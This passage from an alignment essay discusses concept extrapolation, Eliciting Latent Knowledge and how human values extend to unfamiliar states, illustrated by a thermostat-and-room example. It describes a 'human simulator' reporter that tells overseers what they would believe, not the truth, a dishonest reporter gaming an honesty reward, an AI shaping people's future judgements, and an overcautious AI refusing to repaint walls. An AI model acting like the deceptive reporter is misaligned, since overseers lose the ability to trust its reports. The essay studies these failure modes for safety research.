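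But how cautious the AI is depends on which candidate rules it considers. If every room in the records had white walls, a rule that requires white walls for comfort would also fit the records, and an AI that took it seriously would refuse to paint the walls another color. The AI can also be too careless. If all the candidates are functions of temperature, they will all classify a room full of an unfamiliar gas as comfortable when its temperature is right.

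Armstrong also considered a broader safeguard that rewards an AI for keeping every feature of the world close to its usual distribution, using a term such as log Q(e), where Q(e) is the probability of the environment e. An uneven room has probability 0, so the penalty would be infinite. He thought this rule was far too restrictive, since even the date would eventually be out of range, so he suggested letting people name the features that may change. In our example, they would have to list the date and the colour of the walls but not the mixing of air.

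That amounts to a limited set of contexts with a stated boundary, which Armstrong's other arguments also support. He sees no need for a moral theory that works in every possible universe, because it would be harder to find than one that works in ours. We can also avoid some problems by never creating them. For instance, we don't need to know how to treat a race of willing slaves if we never make one. *Concept extrapolation key posts* claims that concept extrapolation is necessary and almost sufficient for aligning AIs. The gas makes "almost sufficient" hard to accept, unless the AI can also notice that something important is missing from every candidate.

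### Asking the AI what is happening

An AI could instead report the facts and leave people to evaluate them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after each possible plan. Its reporter uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

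People can train the reporter only on cases they can judge for themselves, and two very different reporters do equally well on those cases:

- The direct translator maps the predictor's state into the person's concepts and answers from the result.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the camera footage and gives that as its answer.

If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator doesn't. Any mistakes in the training answers favor the simulator, because it reproduces them, while training penalizes the translator for answering those questions correctly.

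Suppose the person in our example is away from home and sees only a display of the room's mean temperature. Whenever the room is evenly heated to 21 degrees, both reporters correctly report that it is comfortable. Now suppose the AI proposes turning off the fan. The display would still show 21, so the simulator reports that the room will be comfortable, and the person approves the plan.

Christiano and colleagues don't use the language of causal abstraction, but their two reporters resemble the two sides of the matching condition for a uniform transformation. The direct translator computes τ(M_L(u, a)), the translated outcome. The simulator computes something close to M_H(τ_U(u), ω(a)), the person's own prediction, adjusted for whatever the person can see. The choice of reporter would hardly matter if the two sides agreed in every context, but the person's model is wrong about uneven rooms,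 and we want an honest reporter to contradict it there. A τ chosen to satisfy uniformity would always agree with the person's model, which is why the mean was counted as comfort.

A disagreement between the two sides is a useful warning that the AI should stop and explain, but it appears only with a better τ than the mean.

Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to train the translator rather than the simulator, and found a counterexample to each. For example, a penalty on complexity favours the translator only if translating the AI's model of the world is simpler than simulating human reasoning, which is no longer true if that model is large enough. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A dishonest reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed to pick any situation consistent with what people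 would see.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl and colleagues (2026) proved that no training strategy based on feedback that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The theorem doesn't rule out that such training might often succeed, or that methods that look inside the agent might do better. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) uses a method of the latter kind, searching a model's internal activations for patterns that indicate the truth when its output is misleading.

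The evidence so far is not very encouraging. *Three Challenges and Two Hopes for Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan et al., 2026) tested methods meant for tasks that people can't supervise. In one challenge, a feature other than truth, such as what humans believe, was more prominent in the data. In another, the task was beyond the model's abilities, and the danger was that a method would give confident answers anyway. The paper's summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that no technique performed reliably well on all the challenges.

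Christiano and colleagues ask a reporter for correct answers only to questions whose answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood the situation. If people believe that miasma causes flu, for instance, the AI doesn't have to work out what "miasma" means in terms of viruses. If an AI builds a strawberry from scratch, it doesn't have to decide whether the result is really a strawberry.

They think this may be enough for safety. As long as the world is going well, it should be obvious whether people are alive, healthy and happy, so if the answer becomes unclear, something has already gone wrong. In the uneven room, it is clear whether a person would be comfortable, even though it is unclear what the temperature is. We can also ask why the display shows 21. The ordinary explanation is that all the air is at 21 degrees, and any other explanation is a warning, even if the person can't follow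 the details.

On this approach, a reporter should be honest in every context where the question has a clear answer, and therefore under every distribution over those contexts. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can find one plausible case where it fails, even if it does well on average. They require the report to be true, which is different from requiring the person's model to match the AI's, and they require this only where the person's concepts apply.

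Christiano and colleagues accept, however, that a reporter of this kind wouldn't reveal tiny machines in someone's brain if the machines' effects looked like ordinary randomness. The person's model already treats such effects as noise, much as "bad luck" covered the uneven room. An AI could therefore do a great deal that looks like noise without making any question ambiguous.

*Constituting What Counts* suggests a different division of work, in which people decide which things exist in a situation and machines infer the processes those things take part in. Its reason is accountability, and it doesn't assume that machines can't do the first task. In the room, the person would decide whether each half counts as a thing with its own temperature, and the AI would predict those temperatures. But the person has never had a reason to divide the room in two, so the AI would have to raise the question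 first.

### When there is no answer to find

The person's values may not apply to the new state, although we have assumed so far that they do and that the AI only has to discover how. Honour once seemed to be a single idea, but has since split into reputation, chastity, integrity, revenge and more. Armstrong expects the same to happen to happiness. He argues that people will then choose which parts to go on calling happiness, because there is no correct answer for them to discover. He adds that some choices would clearly be wrong, such as counting statues of happy people as happy.

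A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* is more pessimistic, and doubts that even one person's values form a coherent system that extends far beyond human circumstances. The commenter suggests that, at best, some core of those values might.

Suppose someone justifies nearly everything they value by the happiness of their ancestors' ghosts, then learns that there are no ghosts. They could give up those values, keep them without the justification, reinterpret "making the ancestors happy" as something more abstract, or keep most of them and revise the ones that the belief in ghosts had distorted. Their old preferences may not favour any of these options.

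By contrast, anyone who walked into a room at 42 degrees on one side and 0 on the other would complain, even if they had never imagined such a room. A state can be new to a person and still have a definite value for them, because their body and habits already determine how they would react.

Now suppose the AI offers a drug that makes people feel pleasantly warm at 0 degrees but doesn't slow their heat loss. Feeling comfortable and having a safe body temperature have nearly always gone together, and the drug separates them. Two sensible people with the same history might disagree about whether someone who has taken it is comfortable, and one person might give different answers depending on how we word the question.

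A total τ has to map this state to some high-level state. We can count the drugged person as either comfortable or uncomfortable and repair the person's model to match. Either choice can satisfy uniformity, which requires agreement in every context. Uniformity therefore forces us to give an answer without providing any evidence for it, and afterwards we can't tell the invented answer from the others.

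A partial τ avoids this by assigning the state no value. We could also keep all the reasonable maps and let the AI prefer one action to another only if it ranks higher under every map. An even room at 21 degrees ranks above an even room at 5 under all of them, so the AI can act on that. The drug's ranking depends on the map, so the AI has to ask about it.

One objection is that an AI can't always wait for an answer, because doing nothing also has consequences and sometimes every available option leads to an unprecedented state. An AI with no ranking of those states might then choose arbitrarily, which could be worse than following an invented value. Christiano and colleagues propose that AI systems should keep people safe by today's standards, preserve people's options, and leave the hard questions to people's future selves. A person judges only what happens to them over the next day or so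 and picks someone to decide after that, usually themselves a day later. That person does the same, and so on. Each judgement then concerns a small change, even if the whole chain leads to a very unfamiliar state.

This works only if the AI doesn't shape the later judgements. A person who spends a year in an uneven room may stop minding it. To reduce this risk, Christiano and colleagues suggest that someone outside a possible future evaluate it, so that an AI gains nothing by making the people in that future easy to please. For subtler influences, such as an advertisement that eventually makes someone enthusiastic about paperclips, they suggest comparing many versions of the person who saw different advertisements. If only one version reaches the strange conclusion, we should distrust that conclusion.

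They also give a case where that comparison fails. Suppose nearly any change to the air would slowly damage people's judgement. Most versions of the person would then reach damaged conclusions, and the version who breathed ordinary air would look like the exception. So they add a preference for the conditions most similar to those people are adapted to. This set of conditions also has a boundary, and choosing it relies on a rough idea of similarity rather than on anything the person has said they want. They point out that people already trust their future selves in this way without AI, with no guarantee that it goes well.

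Trials can extend the set of familiar contexts a little at a time, provided that the person can undo the change and is still able to judge it afterwards. For example, the AI could turn off the fan for ten minutes while the person is in the room, with a switch within reach. The person would then have experienced uneven air and could say what they thought of it. The drug might leave the person unable to judge its effects, and a permanent change to the atmosphere couldn't be undone.
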